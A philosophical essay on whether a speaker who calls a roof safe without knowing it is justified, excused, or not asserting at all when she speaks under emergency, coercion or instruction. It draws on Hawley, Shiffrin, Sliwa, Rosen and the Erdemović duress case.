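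She also has alternatives to "Probably safe". She could shout "Go over the roof!", which makes no claim about the beams, or say "The roof is your best chance", which her evidence supports and which sounds urgent enough to get people moving. She should prefer either of these if it would work. But the mother has asked her directly whether the roof is safe, and may notice that neither reply answers the question. So an emergency can justify the flat assertion, but probably less often than people imagine.

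The comparison with "probably" also helps to choose between the three readings. The flat answer moves the family because they take a surveyor to know about the roof. If they all understood that she was guessing, or that nobody could be expected to know, "The roof is safe" would be little more informative or useful to them than "The roof is probably safe". A short sentence may be easier to hear over the noise, which could be enough to explain the shout on the platform. Otherwise, flat words work better than hedged ones only when the hearers think the speaker has warrant that she lacks. The outweighing reading is therefore right for the burning house, because the surveyor breaks the norm and the danger on the stairs justifies her in breaking it.

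If the smoke came from a burnt pan and the stairs were clear, she is like the man who breaks into a house he reasonably but wrongly believes to be on fire. She is justified if justification depends on her evidence, but only excused if it depends on the facts. If the fire is real, her justification lasts only as long as the danger to the family. Suppose they reach the house next door and a firefighter asks her whether the roof will bear his crew. Her evidence about the beams is hardly any better than before, and he has time to listen, so she should tell him that she has never inspected the roof.

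## Whether a coerced speaker asserts at all

Suppose there is no fire, but the seller points a gun at the surveyor and orders her to tell the family that the roof is safe. She has never been up there and would have told them that if not for the gun, but she says, "The roof is safe."

She could argue, as in the burning house case, that refusing would have been worse. She could also claim that she asserted nothing, because she was only saying the words the seller demanded. This second defence is nullification, and if it succeeds, she needs neither a justification nor an excuse.

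### The persecuted Christian

Michael Dummett describes persecutors who force a Christian to trample on a crucifix. Such persecutors might also force him to say that Jesus Christ is the offspring of the devil. They may know that he will not believe it, but what matters to both sides is whether he says it. Philosophers call such a forced statement a capitulation.

Tim Kenyon denies that a capitulation is an assertion. In *Assertion and capitulation* (2010), he defends the principle that an utterance's context can nullify the speech act its words would normally perform. *Coercion and Lies* (Hawley 2017) explains that Kenyon compares capitulation to speech in the theatre. Listeners who know that somebody forced a speaker to say something should not expect him to defend or retract it, and they are not entitled to act on it.

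Roy Sorensen thinks that a capitulation can be a lie, though a forgivable one. He asks why victims try so desperately not to say the words if saying them is not asserting them. Kenyon answers that their pride, dignity and self-determination are at stake. Dummett's example supports Kenyon, since a devout Christian might dread trampling on the crucifix just as much, and trampling is not an assertion. Sorensen's better argument is that people often speak under some duress, and we still call what they say assertion. Pressure ranges from slight embarrassment to torture, so anyone who thinks that coercion nullifies assertion has to accept many borderline cases.

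Sorensen also discusses Iraq under Saddam Hussein, where people had to praise the dictator to one another and to foreign visitors. Jennifer Saul finds it somewhat reasonable to say that such statements stop being lies when everyone has to make them and everyone knows they are false. But she thinks this view loses something, because one of the terrible things a totalitarian state does is force its people to lie. Hawley suggests Kenyon could answer that it is also terrible to have to perform constantly in a drearily predictable play.

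The Christian's statement is both openly insincere and coerced, and either feature might stop it from being an assertion. The two can occur separately. A student who denies plagiarism when everybody knows he is guilty is openly insincere, but nobody has coerced him. A hostage is coerced when her captors make her sound natural on the telephone, yet her listeners can't tell that anything is wrong. Philosophers also disagree about whether statements like the student's are assertions. Krstic (2021) lists Kenyon and Hawley among those who doubt that they are, and Marsili among those who argue that they are. If only open insincerity nullified assertion, the hostage would be asserting what she says. Hawley argues that coercion is enough by itself to nullify assertion.

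### Threats that leave a choice

Hawley begins with coercion that overwhelms the victim's will. If someone grips your hand and makes it write a sentence, you have not asserted the sentence. The same is true of hypnosis, if it can force a person to speak, and of torture that leaves a person too disoriented to choose. Such speech resembles talking in one's sleep. It may be evidence about the speaker, as a car in the driveway is evidence that its owner is at home, but the speaker is not telling anybody anything. A politician who knows that she talks in her sleep may be at fault for dozing off in public, but what she says while asleep is not a lie.

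The surveyor, by contrast, is under duress, because she can still refuse but the gun makes refusing very dangerous. Hawley distinguishes the two kinds of coercion by their effect on the victim rather than by the method, since the same threat may paralyse one person and leave another able to weigh her options.

So the surveyor cannot claim that she did not act. In *The Possibility of Choice* (2011), Japa Pallikkathayil likewise rejects the idea that coerced people are incapable of genuine action. If the threat nullifies the surveyor's assertion, it must do so even though she still acted.

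### From gifts and promises to assertions

Coercion also has this effect on gifts. If you hand over your money because a robber threatens you, you choose to hand it over, but you do not give it to him as a gift, and you do him no wrong if you later take it back. Taking back a real gift would wrong the recipient, even if you had a good reason.

Most philosophers think that a promise extracted by a threat also fails to bind. The victim says "I promise", but she does not wrong the person who threatened her if she later doesn't do what she said she would. By contrast, David Owens points out that someone who breaks a valid promise should still feel guilt and apologise, even when breaking it is the right thing to do.

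Pallikkathayil explains these effects in terms of what she calls normative authority. People can normally choose to change what they and others are permitted or obliged to do, for example by consenting. In *The Possibility of Choice*, she argues that coercion deprives its victims of this ability. For example, a robbery victim acts when she hands over her money, but her act does not transfer ownership to the robber.

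Hawley applies the idea to assertion, and her argument comes to this:

1. A person who asserts something makes herself answerable for its truth and permits her hearers to rely on her.
2. She does this by exercising her normative authority.
3. Coercion impairs its victim's normative authority, as it does with gifts and promises.
4. So a coerced speaker does not make herself answerable for the truth of what she says.
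5. So her words do not have the normative force of an assertion, and since a lie is a kind of assertion, they are not a lie.

Premise 1 is widely accepted, and Williamson himself writes that asserting something makes the speaker responsible for its truth. Richard Moran's work supports premise 2. He thinks taking on this responsibility expresses a person's freedom, so it makes sense only if she does it consciously.

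Premise 3 is more controversial, because philosophers disagree about which coerced promises are invalid. Owens thinks that coercion invalidates a promise only if it wrongs the promisor, and parents who coerce their children into behaving better might not wrong them. John Deigh thinks that an army forced to surrender may be bound by its promise not to resume fighting. Seana Shiffrin distinguishes promises that the coercer scripts from promises that the victim initiates. *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (Shiffrin 2019) describes a racketeer who wants a shop-owner to promise him $500 a week in protection money. She refuses, but offers to hire his son as a clerk. Shiffrin thinks that the offer has some moral force because the shop-owner devised it herself, although the racketeer has no standing to demand that she keep it.

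If the same distinction applies to assertion, it matters whether the surveyor says only what the seller told her to say. Suppose she adds, without his asking, that an engineer approved the roof last spring. She said that the roof was safe because she was held at gunpoint, but she invented the engineer herself, so that statement is harder for her to disclaim.

Philosophers also differ over what to call words that lack normative force. Chwang, in *On Coerced Promises*, argues that coerced promises create no new moral reasons to keep them, but he still calls them promises. Hawley prefers to put coerced "assertions" in quotation marks and thinks that nothing of substance depends on this. The choice may not affect what the speaker owes anyone, but it does affect whether she violates the norm of assertion. If the surveyor makes an assertion without force, she has still asserted something she doesn't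 know and so violated the knowledge norm. If she makes no assertion, the norm does not apply to her. The second description fits better with the idea that answerability distinguishes an assertion from an actor's lines, since words without force leave her answerable to nobody.

### Whether she should have said the words

Even if the surveyor asserted nothing, she may have been wrong to speak as she did. Hawley imagines a neighbour who threatens to graffiti your front door unless you pay for a hitman to kill her ex-husband. The money you hand over is not a gift, but paying is still wrong because you have valued your paintwork above a man's life. If she instead threatens to injure your children unless you pay for some ugly garden ornaments, you are justified in paying.

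The same is true of words. Suppose a colleague threatens to bad-mouth you to the dean unless you promise to mark his students' exams, and you say that you promise. You have not really promised, but he will now leave the marking to you, and the students will not graduate unless somebody does it. This ruins your partner's weekend, and your partner may fairly think you should have put up with the bad-mouthing.

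Whether a coerced speaker is justified therefore depends on how serious the threat is and what effects her words will have. If she is not justified, the threat may still reduce her blame, which is a different defence. Whether the Christian speaks truly hardly matters, because his persecutors know why he is speaking. Some people in his position would find insincerity unbearable, while others would think it more dignified to keep their real beliefs to themselves. Citizens who praise a dictator to one another do not deceive their listeners either. But Hawley observes that even obviously insincere praise might gradually make a regime seem normal, and whether it does is an empirical question.

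### The murderer at the door

Shiffrin defends a related idea in her book *Speech Matters* (2014). In a 1797 reply to Benjamin Constant, Immanuel Kant argued that if a murderer comes to your door and asks where his intended victim is hiding, and you know the answer, you have no right to lie to him. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) places Kant's essay in the philosophy of law, not ethics. Kant claimed that a right to lie would threaten the possibility of contracts and so wrong humanity in general, an argument he had taken from a pamphlet that Michaelis presented at Göttingen in 1750.

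Shiffrin is nearly as strict about lying as Kant. She thinks people need to be able to trust one another's statements, above all during a conflict, and that a liar acts on a motive that would make such trust irrational. But she allows a false answer to the murderer because he has created a "justified suspended context", in which there is good reason to suspend the usual presumption that people are speaking truthfully. Telling him where the victim is would make you complicit in his crime, so the presumption cannot apply to that information. *Thinkers, Lies, and Freedom of Speech* (Scanlon 2017) quotes her as saying the presumption is suspended only "between the two of you with respect to that information". Politeness between hosts and guests can create a milder suspended context.

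The permission is therefore narrow. As Simpson explains in a review of *Speech Matters*, you may tell the murderer something false about where the victim is, but you may not invent an elaborate story or pretend to help him while you work against him.

Kate Greasley and Christopher Mills ask why the permission should stop there. If the murderer has violated his duties to us, and especially if he has lied, perhaps we no longer owe him truthfulness about anything. Shiffrin replies that her argument depends on complicity, not on what the murderer has forfeited. She thinks we owe people respect because they have moral capacities, whether or not they use them well. A wrongdoer usually needs other people's help to return to the moral community, and he needs to be able to believe what they tell him.

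Simpson doubts that so much depends on a lie. If we can rebuild relations with someone who has committed violence, we can presumably rebuild them with someone who tricked him. He suggests that we have ordinary reasons not to manipulate murderers, which emergencies can override. This is the outweighing reading again, and it makes the householder's defence a justification rather than a nullification. Owens's remark about apologies gives Shiffrin some support on the narrow point. If the householder had broken a real obligation to the murderer for a good reason, we might expect her to owe him an apology, and it would be strange to think that she does. But Simpson seems right about the elaborate story. If telling it is the only way to save the victim, it is hard to believe that the murderer's chances of rehabilitation should stop you.

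On Shiffrin's account, the presumption is suspended even if the murderer asks the householder politely and makes no threat, because he means to use the answer to commit a crime. Hawley's account requires a threat to the speaker, but the people the speaker is ordered to address may have done nothing wrong.

The surveyor is speaking to such people, since the family wants to know about the roof in order to live under it. Telling them the truth would not make her anyone's accomplice, and she comes closer to complicity by saying what the seller wants. The argument about the murderer therefore doesn't permit her to mislead them. Even if the family could see that she was insincere, that would not be enough for Shiffrin, who holds that a lie can be wrong even if it is neither meant nor likely to deceive. So the surveyor escapes the norm of assertion only if being threatened with a gun exempts her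 from it.

### When the listener does not know about the threat

Suppose the seller makes the surveyor telephone the family and sound natural while he listens. The family thanks her and arranges to move in on Friday.

Hawley maintains that a coerced speaker asserts nothing, even to listeners like these. She thinks it would be dangerous to treat coerced gifts and promises as real whenever the recipient is innocent, and especially wrong for others to enforce the resulting obligations. If a robber makes you hand your savings to a passing stranger, the stranger's innocence does not make the money his. If he has come to depend on it, you have a reason to consider him, but he still has no right to keep it. Similarly, the family's ignorance is a reason for the surveyor not to speak, but it does not make her words an assertion.

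This is persuasive about money but less so about assertion. Denying that a robber's victim has made a gift protects her from losing what is hers, whereas denying that the surveyor has asserted anything protects the surveyor from having to answer to the family, who are the people in danger. The seller loses nothing by the denial, because he only wanted the family to hear the words.

An assertion also leaves much less to enforce than a promise does. A promise creates an obligation to do something later, but Hawley notes that a speaker mostly meets or breaks the obligations of assertion at the moment she speaks. On some views, the main obligation that remains is to defend or retract what she said, and the surveyor ought to retract it. As soon as she is safe, she should ring the family and tell them that she has never inspected the roof. Hawley can explain this by the family's reliance on her.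 But people who rely on what a surveyor told them, and who can expect her to correct it, are treating her words just as they would an assertion.

Contract law offers a middle position. Replying to Prince Saprai, Shiffrin discusses the rule that a contract made under duress is voidable but not void, so it stands unless the victim objects. A coerced assertion to an unsuspecting listener may work similarly. It counts as an assertion until the speaker disowns it by revealing the threat, and after that nobody may hold her to it. This would explain why the surveyor has to contact the family and why she need not defend the claim afterwards. But the family is unprotected until she contacts them, and a retraction is useless if the beam has already given way on Friday night.

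A coerced confession makes nullification look more attractive, because the speaker is the one who suffers if people take her words at face value. Rachel McKinney has written about extracted speech, which Concept Cartography's entry on *extracted speech* defines as speech that an agent is "in some sense" made to produce. She is particularly interested in cases where extracting the speech wrongs the speaker. The entry gives the example of the Central Park Five, five boys of colour in New York who gave false confessions under compulsion and went to prison for an attack they had not committed. The voidable view lets a victim disown her words completely, so it avoids the monstrous conclusion that the boys had to answer for their confessions because some of the people who heard them did not know how the police obtained them. It also allows for the fact that the boys' words harmed mainly themselves,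 while the surveyor's words endanger people who trusted her.

Speakers can sometimes tell listeners about a threat without alerting the person making it. Soldiers and security staff may agree on a duress signal, such as a fixed phrase or crossed fingers, and the captured crew of the USS *Pueblo* improvised signals in North Korea. Hawley says a signal makes it easier to justify speaking falsely, because innocent listeners are less likely to be deceived. If what the listener knows also affects whether the speaker asserts anything, a signal can affect that too, because a family that recognises it is in the same position as a family that can see the gun.

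### A surveyor who merely lacks evidence

Hawley and Shiffrin are mainly concerned with lies. Hawley concentrates on statements the speaker knows to be false, and Shiffrin defines a lie as representing as true something one does not believe. The surveyor does not know that the roof is unsafe. If she has no opinion about it, she meets Shiffrin's definition. But if she supposes without evidence that it is sound, as in the base version, she is not lying on either account.

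Hawley's argument still applies to a coerced speaker who lacks adequate grounds, because it doesn't require her statement to be false or insincere. Hawley suggests that the obligations a speaker normally takes on may include one to speak knowledgeably. If coercion can stop a speaker from becoming answerable for the truth of what she says, it can also stop her from becoming answerable for having grounds to say it.

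But the threat has to be the reason she speaks. Hawley sets aside people who would have said the same thing anyway, such as citizens who must praise their country's landscape and do find it beautiful. The careless surveyor in the base version called the roof safe without any threat. If the seller had drawn his gun just as she was about to say it, the gun would hardly have stopped her careless statement from being an assertion. Only a surveyor who would otherwise have admitted her ignorance can plausibly claim that, because of the threat, she asserted nothing.

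Suppose she is such a surveyor, and the family can see the gun. Nobody would ask her how she knows that the roof is safe, and if the father relied on her answer, he could not reasonably complain that she had told him so. The family discounts her words because they know she would have said them whatever she believed. Her words are not openly insincere, since the family does not know what she believes. So nullification does not depend on the speaker's disbelief, and it is as plausible for her as for the Christian when the audience knows about the threat.

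What the family knows about the threat matters, as well as whether they know of it. Suppose the father seizes the gun and orders the surveyor to say honestly whether the roof is safe. Hawley thinks that someone coerced in this way can stay silent, say what she believes, or say the opposite and try to appear sincere. These options assume that she has a belief to reveal. If the surveyor says she doesn't know and the father refuses to accept it, she may blurt out "It's safe" to satisfy him. He has himself to blame if he believes her. But the mother, who wanted no part in the threat, may also believe her, because people often tell the truth when someone threatens them for lying. The mother can see the gun and still be misled about how much the surveyor knows. Hawley would say that the surveyor asserts nothing here either, but towards the mother her words function much as they do on the telephone.

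Nullification is least convincing when the surveyor speaks to the family by telephone. They take her to be giving a professional opinion, and she knows that they will. It is more accurate to say that she asserts that the roof is safe and violates the norm of assertion, but can cite a very serious threat in her defence. This defence is easier for her than for a liar because she lacks evidence about the roof. If she had seen the rotten beam, she would be saving her own life by sending a family to sleep beneath it, and Hawley doubts that even a threat of death justifies doing something horrendous to other people. As it is, she knows only that she has not checked, and most roofs are sound. She also has until Friday to tell them the truth, if the seller lets her go before then.

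## Why and when a threat excuses

If the surveyor on the telephone does assert that the roof is safe, the threat justifies her when giving in was the right choice, and can at most excuse her when she should have refused.

In *The Power of Excuses*, Sliwa gives one example of a threat that justifies a lie and another of a threat that may only excuse it. In the first, a villain threatens to kill someone's child unless she compliments his hideous sweater. She is justified in lying to him, so she needs no excuse. In the second, the police intimidate a witness into giving false testimony, and a court convicts an innocent person. The interrogation is distressing but not violent, and what the police threaten is less serious than years in prison. The witness ought to have refused, but the pressure may still excuse her. A sensible friend would advise praising the sweater but not giving the false testimony.

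The excuse is harder to explain than the justification because the witness knew what she was saying and knew it was wrong. Duff, in *Excuses, Moral and Legal*, points out that someone who pleads duress as an excuse accepts that she must answer for the act but claims that condemning her would be unfair. Philosophers disagree about why it would be unfair. The answer matters in practice because, as the legal theorist Finkelstein observes, we can't decide whether duress should be a defence to murder without knowing why it is a defence at all.

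### Threats that overwhelm the speaker

The simplest explanation of why a threat excuses is that terror stops people from thinking clearly. On this view, a person is to blame only if she can recognise reasons and act on them, and a bad enough threat can temporarily take that ability away. In *Distinctive Duress*, Agule quotes Sylvia Rich's description of "a fear so great that it supersedes the agent's usual moral reasoning". A suspect who makes up a story after hours of interrogation may be in this state. He still chooses his words, unlike Hawley's torture victim, who is too disoriented to choose, but he can no longer think clearly about whether to say them.

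Sliwa develops this idea into a general account of excuses. When someone does wrong, we normally infer that she lacked a morally adequate intention at that moment. An excuse blocks this inference by showing that something else went wrong. For example, Jones, who has every reason to think the white powder is sugar, stirs poison into Smith's tea while intending only to sweeten it. A person under duress may likewise intend to tell the truth but lose the self-control to act on that intention. If this is right, one account covers both honest mistakes and fear, which Littlejohn doubted was possible.

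Losing self-control is different from weakness of will. Austin describes a diner who calmly takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert when there is only one for each guest. On Sliwa's account, he has given up his intention to take one portion, so he has no excuse. Someone who "snaps" still has her good intention, but it no longer guides what she does.

Both explanations have trouble with people who stay calm. Sliwa considers someone who coolly calculates the risks and then steals a wallet because of a threat to her child. In Sliwa's view, the threat does not excuse her, because it affected neither her reasoning nor her self-control, but it probably justifies the theft. This answer works for the theft, but it leaves no defence for a calm person who gives in to a threat when she should have refused.

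Many coerced speakers are calm in this sense, because they have to be convincing. Richard Holton and Stephen Shute, whom Sliwa cites, suggest that an attacker who puts on gloves to avoid leaving fingerprints has not lost self-control. By the same test, a surveyor who manages to sound natural on the telephone has kept much of her self-control. It is doubtful that even the intimidated witness has lost self-control, because Sliwa thinks that people lose it in an instant, and the witness testifies in court, presumably some time after the interrogation.

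### The soldier at Pilica

Rosen's *Culpability and Duress* (2014) examines a real case that is much harder to explain by panic. Dražen Erdemović was a 23-year-old private in the Bosnian Serb army. On 16 July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, his superiors sent his unit to a farm near Pilica. Buses brought Bosnian Muslim civilians there throughout the day, and soldiers lined them up in groups of about ten with their backs to a firing squad. Erdemović objected, and his comrades told him that he could hand over his rifle and stand in the line himself. The shooting lasted from 10 a.m. until about 3 p.m. He estimated that he killed about 70 people.

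Erdemović's testimony appears in the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia's judgment *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1998). "I was not afraid for myself at that point, not that much," he said. He said he would have run away if he had been alone, but he had a wife and a baby son. He also said refusing would have changed nothing. So he understood what he was doing, had reasons for it, and continued for hours. Rosen argues that a man in his position may not be morally blameworthy even though what he did was impermissible and he chose it freely.

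The courts treated Erdemovic differently. He pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, and a trial chamber sentenced him to ten years in November 1996. It rejected his plea of extreme necessity because the defence had produced nothing to corroborate his story. In October 1997 the appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. The ICTY's *Erdemovic case* (1997) reports that Judges McDonald and Vohrah, in the majority, argued that criminals must not be able to give their agents impunity by threatening them. They added that soldiers accept a risk of dying, and that a court can do justice to a coerced man by reducing his sentence, if necessary to nothing.

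Judge Stephen dissented. He thought that the English authorities, which held that a person ought to die himself rather than kill an innocent, had not considered a victim whom nobody could save. On Erdemović's account, the prisoners would have died whatever he did. In *Duress, demanding heroism, and proportionality*, Chiesa Aponte also concludes that Erdemović should have been able to plead duress, and that the defence should usually succeed if refusing could not have prevented the harm.

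The appeal judges sent the case back because Erdemović had not understood the charges when he pleaded guilty. He pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime. The new trial chamber accepted that he had acted under threat of death. According to the ICTY's *Case Information Sheet*, the chamber counted the duress in his favour, along with his age, remorse and cooperation, and in March 1998 sentenced him to five years in prison. He was released early, in August 1999.

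One can accept this ruling and still agree with Rosen about blame. The majority's strongest argument was that the rule would influence other soldiers and commanders, but that influence does not affect how much blame Erdemović deserved. McDonald and Vohrah even relied on the principle that a person who acts under duress is less blameworthy. The result should still trouble anyone who thinks, as Duff does, that what makes moral blame unjust should in principle also prevent a conviction. Duff allows exceptions for practical obstacles, so the majority's defenders would have to show that acquitting men like Erdemović would be dangerous enough to justify convicting someone who may not deserve it.

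### What others can fairly expect

If a clear-headed person can have an excuse, it must come from something other than confusion. Agule describes David Brink and Dana Nelkin's view that responsibility requires both the capacity to recognise and act on reasons and a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. A threat can leave the capacity intact and still make the opportunity unfair, because doing the right thing would require too great a sacrifice. In Duff's version, a threat excuses someone if others could not reasonably have expected her to resist it. As in Gardner's account, "expected" here means demanded rather than predicted.

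The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code has a similar standard. It allows a defence of duress if someone used or threatened unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness" in the defendant's situation "would have been unable to resist". Agule notes that "unable" is ambiguous. A firm person could resist almost any threat, but there are many that we cannot reasonably expect such a person to resist.

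This explanation can seem to turn every excuse into a permission, because if nobody could reasonably expect the witness to refuse, it is hard to see why she ought to have refused. She ought to have refused because the innocent defendant had a claim to honest evidence, which the police could not cancel by frightening her. She wronged him, and anybody who knew the facts should have tried to stop her, but he might still admit that he could not have asked her to hold out. The fair-opportunity view lacks a way to decide how much is too much to ask.

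Rosen offers a reason for drawing the line in one place rather than another. His argument has three steps:

1. An act is blameworthy only if it shows insufficient concern for the people it affects.
2. A thoroughly decent person, who cares enough about morality, will not always be moved to do what he knows he ought to do.
3. So if a threat is one to which such a person might yield, yielding to it need not show insufficient concern, and the person who yields is not to blame.

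The second step is the controversial one, and the massacre is a severe test of it, because it is hard to believe that somebody who cared enough about 70 people would shoot them one after another. Rosen's case is stronger because Erdemović could not save them. If he could have, killing them would have shown how little he valued their lives compared with his own. Since refusing would only have added his death to theirs, the killings show much less about how he valued their lives.

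Baron (2014), in *Culpability, Excuse, and the 'Ill Will' Condition*, accepts that such cases need explaining but disputes the first step, which Rosen considers relatively uncontroversial. Agule shares this doubt and says that the condition does not account well for negligence. The surveyor in the base version may have been fond of the family, but she is still to blame for telling them that the roof was safe. Rosen could reply that a person who really cared would have fetched the ladder. That is plausible for someone with a free afternoon, but less so for a conscientious surveyor who forgets to check one beam. If people can deserve blame without any lack of concern, a coerced speaker cannot escape blame just by showing that she cared enough.

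Baron also disagrees with Rosen about the border between excuse and justification. She thinks a justification requires only a reasonable belief, even if it is false. So if a real gun would justify the surveyor's assertion, a toy gun that would fool anybody can justify it too.

### Agule's good parents

Agule thinks some people who act under duress fit neither of the usual defences. Attention and willpower are limited, so people do better if they are especially sensitive to what matters most in their lives. A good friend notices that you are hurting before others do. But someone who is very alert to some reasons will be less alert to others and will sometimes do wrong as a result.

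Absalom, a former amateur boxer, sees a teenager threatening his young son to get the boy's bag. He runs out and punches the teenager several times, although just opening the door would have scared him off. Abra lives in a poor but peaceful country and submits fraudulent papers to get her children to the front of a long queue for visas, ahead of families whose children need to emigrate just as much. Both do wrong because they are good parents, and Agule argues that they deserve a defence he calls distinctive duress. It resembles a justification because the act comes from a good character working properly, and it resembles an excuse because we cannot reasonably expect such a person to notice or respond to the reasons against the act.

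Agule does not want to call this an ordinary excuse, partly because it would be condescending to tell Absalom that he was not in command of himself when he defended his son. That objection is fair against the view that threats excuse by overwhelming people, but it has less force against Duff's view, on which an excuse presents the speaker as a responsible agent. Abra and Absalom act wrongly, but Agule thinks blaming them would be unfair, so their defence is an excuse in the broad sense, with an unusual explanation.

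The explanation suits Erdemović, who talked more about his wife and child than about himself, better than it suits Abra. She spent several weeks deciding and made a list of pros and cons, so it is hard to believe that she could not have taken the other families into account. Agule concedes that people will dispute any particular case, and insists only that some such cases exist. Good traits do sometimes lead to wrongdoing, but this does not show that the wrongdoer is blameless. Sliwa denies that a friend who gives a false alibi out of loyalty is excused, and most people would probably agree, although loyalty is a good trait in a friend. Nobody has threatened the friend or Abra, and the threat seems to matter more to the excuse than Agule allows.

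### What decides a case

The theories disagree about why duress excuses, but they allow much the same considerations in judging a particular speaker. The law report *Prosecutor v. Erdemović (Sentencing Appeal)* (2021) lists several that international law recognises: a serious threat to life and limb, whether the accused had a moral choice, proportionality, and whether the crime would have happened anyway.

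The threat must be grave, and the speaker must have good reason to believe it. Erdemović said he had seen enough in the preceding days to know that commanders had people killed for disobedience. The surveyor has much less reason to give in to a seller who shouts "I'll kill you" over the phone from another country than to one holding a gun.

The harm to the people she misleads weighs against excusing her, and so does the chance that her refusal would protect them. On the second point, most coerced speakers have a weaker case than Erdemović. The family will move in because the surveyor says the roof is safe, and they may not if she refuses to say it. Her case would be closer to his if the seller had another surveyor willing to say it instead.

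She also usually has more alternatives than a soldier in a firing squad. She might stay silent, cut off the call, say "It looks fine from here", or agree to speak and warn the family an hour later. If one of these would keep her safe, the threat does not excuse the flat assertion, because it did not force her to make it. But a frightened person may not think of these alternatives, and it would be harsh to judge her by a list that someone else drew up at leisure.

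The last consideration is whether she is responsible for being in this situation. In *Causing the Conditions of Defense*, Alexander (2021) imagines that Alice wants to flood Ben's farm. She blows up a dam, which endangers a town, and then saves the town by diverting the river onto the farm. Diverting the river was the right thing to do by then, but Alice is still culpable for blowing up the dam so that she could divert it. A surveyor who arranged for the seller to threaten her, so that she could call the roof safe and blame him, would be in the same position. The threat might give her a defense for what she said on the telephone, but not for arranging to be threatened.

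Carelessness is a milder case, for example if she had heard that the seller bullied surveyors but took the job anyway. Some American federal courts and state codes deny the defence of duress to people who negligently exposed themselves to coercion. Kerr (2026), in *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress*, argues for changing those rules. Morally, Kerr seems to be right, since taking a job with an unpleasant client is a small fault, and blaming her for everything the seller later forced her to do would be disproportionate. Sliwa is stricter, and holds that losing self-control does not excuse a person who lost it through negligence.

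### Three threats and two roofs

Suppose the seller threatens to shoot the surveyor, or to have her dismissed by her firm, whose biggest client he is, or to tell the family that she failed her first surveying exam. In each case, she did nothing to bring the threat about and knows that he will carry it out if she hedges or stays silent.

Suppose also that the family asks about one of two roofs. One covers a garden shed, where a leak would spoil a few boxes, and the other covers the bedrooms. She has not inspected it, but she has noticed from the street that the ridge sags, and she won't be able to warn the family before they move in.

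| Threat | Shed roof | Bedroom roof |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Justified | Probably wrong, but excused |
| Dismissal | Justified if she can soon put it right, otherwise perhaps excused | Wrong, and the threat only reduces the blame |
| Embarrassment | Wrong, though not seriously | Wrong, with no excuse |

The threat of death in the shed case is like the threat in the sweater case. In the bedroom case, whether she should speak depends on how dangerous she thinks the roof is. If there is an even chance that it will kill a family of four, speaking leads to two deaths on average, while refusing leads to one, her own. If the chance is below one in four, speaking leads to fewer deaths on average than refusing. But she would be shifting a danger from herself to people who trust her, so speaking may be wrong even when the chance is somewhat below one in four. If it is wrong, hardly anyone could fairly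 demand that she die to avoid it.

A surveyor who loses her job suffers a serious harm, especially if she has children to support, but we can reasonably expect her to accept it rather than put a family under a sagging roof. Agule's account might excuse her more readily if worry about her children kept her from thinking about the danger. That seems too lenient, because a good parent who inspects roofs for a living should still notice that the people asking her about this one have children too. People may quickly forgive her for what she says about the shed in the exam, but mostly because so little depends on it.

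The theories differ most on the surveyor who speaks to save her life while still thinking clearly. If duress excuses only by disabling people, she has no excuse, and Sliwa would have to say either that her assertion was justified or that she is to blame for it. She can have an excuse on both the fair-opportunity view and Rosen's view. Whether she can have one on Agule's view depends on whom she is thinking of, because that view fits a mother who wants to get home to her children better than someone who simply wants to live.

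Sliwa and the Model Penal Code also disagree about a surveyor who panics at the thought of the family hearing about her exam. Sliwa allows for unusual sensitivities, so the surveyor has an excuse if she really lost self-control through no fault of her own, though Sliwa would ask why she had taken no precautions against a weakness she knew about. The Model Penal Code would give her no defence, because the seller did not threaten force and a person of reasonable firmness would have resisted.

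The comparison between the two roofs counts against the view that duress excuses people only by disabling them. If terror had made the surveyor unable to think, it would excuse her equally whether she was speaking about the shed or the bedrooms. Yet most of us expect her to withstand more pressure when lives are at stake, which makes sense if the excuse depends on what others can fairly ask of her. Loss of control can still excuse some speakers, and it is the best defence for the speaker who panics about her exam. But the surveyor who calmly says "The roof is safe" with a gun at her head does not need that defence, because few people could honestly claim a right to expect her to refuse.

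## Speaking under instruction

Suppose now that nobody threatens the surveyor. She works for a firm and has not been on the roof. On her way to see the family, she takes a call from her manager. He might say, "Priya inspected the roof on Monday and it's sound, so tell them it's safe." He might say, "Read them the firm's statement, which says the roof is safe." Or he might say, "Just tell them it's safe." In each case, she can later tell the family that she was following instructions.

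If a surveyor told clients that a roof was safe, her plea "I was told to say it" is incomplete until she explains what she was told. If the instruction mentioned Priya's inspection, it gave her evidence about the roof. If she was asked to read a statement, she became a spokesperson, and the claim may be the firm's rather than hers. If she was told only "Just tell them it's safe," she had a motive to speak but no evidence and no role as a spokesperson. A single phone call can do more than one of these things.

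### When an instruction is evidence

If Priya did inspect the roof and found it sound, the surveyor can learn this from her manager, just as people learn most things from others. Her assertion then satisfies even the knowledge norm. If the manager invented the inspection and she had no reason to suspect it, her mistake is as reasonable as the one she made with the forged report. His rank makes no difference, because a colleague who told her about the inspection would have given her the same evidence.

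A manager's instruction to "just tell them it's safe" can give an employee evidence that a roof is safe, if he rarely says it without grounds. Suppose that four in five roofs of the same age are sound. If he says it about roughly 95% of the sound roofs and 5% of the unsound ones, the instruction raises the chance that this roof is sound from 80% to nearly 99%. But if he says it about every roof that a client wants to sell, the chance stays at 80%.

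It is therefore reasonable to rely on a superior who is in a position to know, who seems to be passing on a finding, and who would probably have said something else if the finding had been different. That reliance could become unreasonable if the surveyor noticed that the ridge sags or remembered that Priya has been on leave since Friday, if the manager couldn't say who went up, or if the seller were the firm's biggest client. The client's importance would give the manager a reason to call the roof safe whether or not it is, though it wouldn't show that the roof is unsafe. A surveyor who has such a doubt should ring Priya. If she avoids ringing because she would rather not find out, she can't plead a reasonable mistake.

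Lackey thinks that an expert sometimes needs more than this. In her best-known example, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a colleague who told her the diagnosis but not the reasons for it. According to *Knowledge and Assertion*, a critique of her argument, Lackey holds that such a speaker clearly knows what she asserts but lacks the authority to assert it. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reply that the division of labour in science makes isolated second-hand assertions by experts inevitable and frequent. Such assertions are also inevitable and frequent in a busy surveying firm, so Priya's findings probably give the surveyor enough warrant. But the surveyor should still say "My colleague inspected it on Monday," because the family may have questions about the beams that only Priya can answer.

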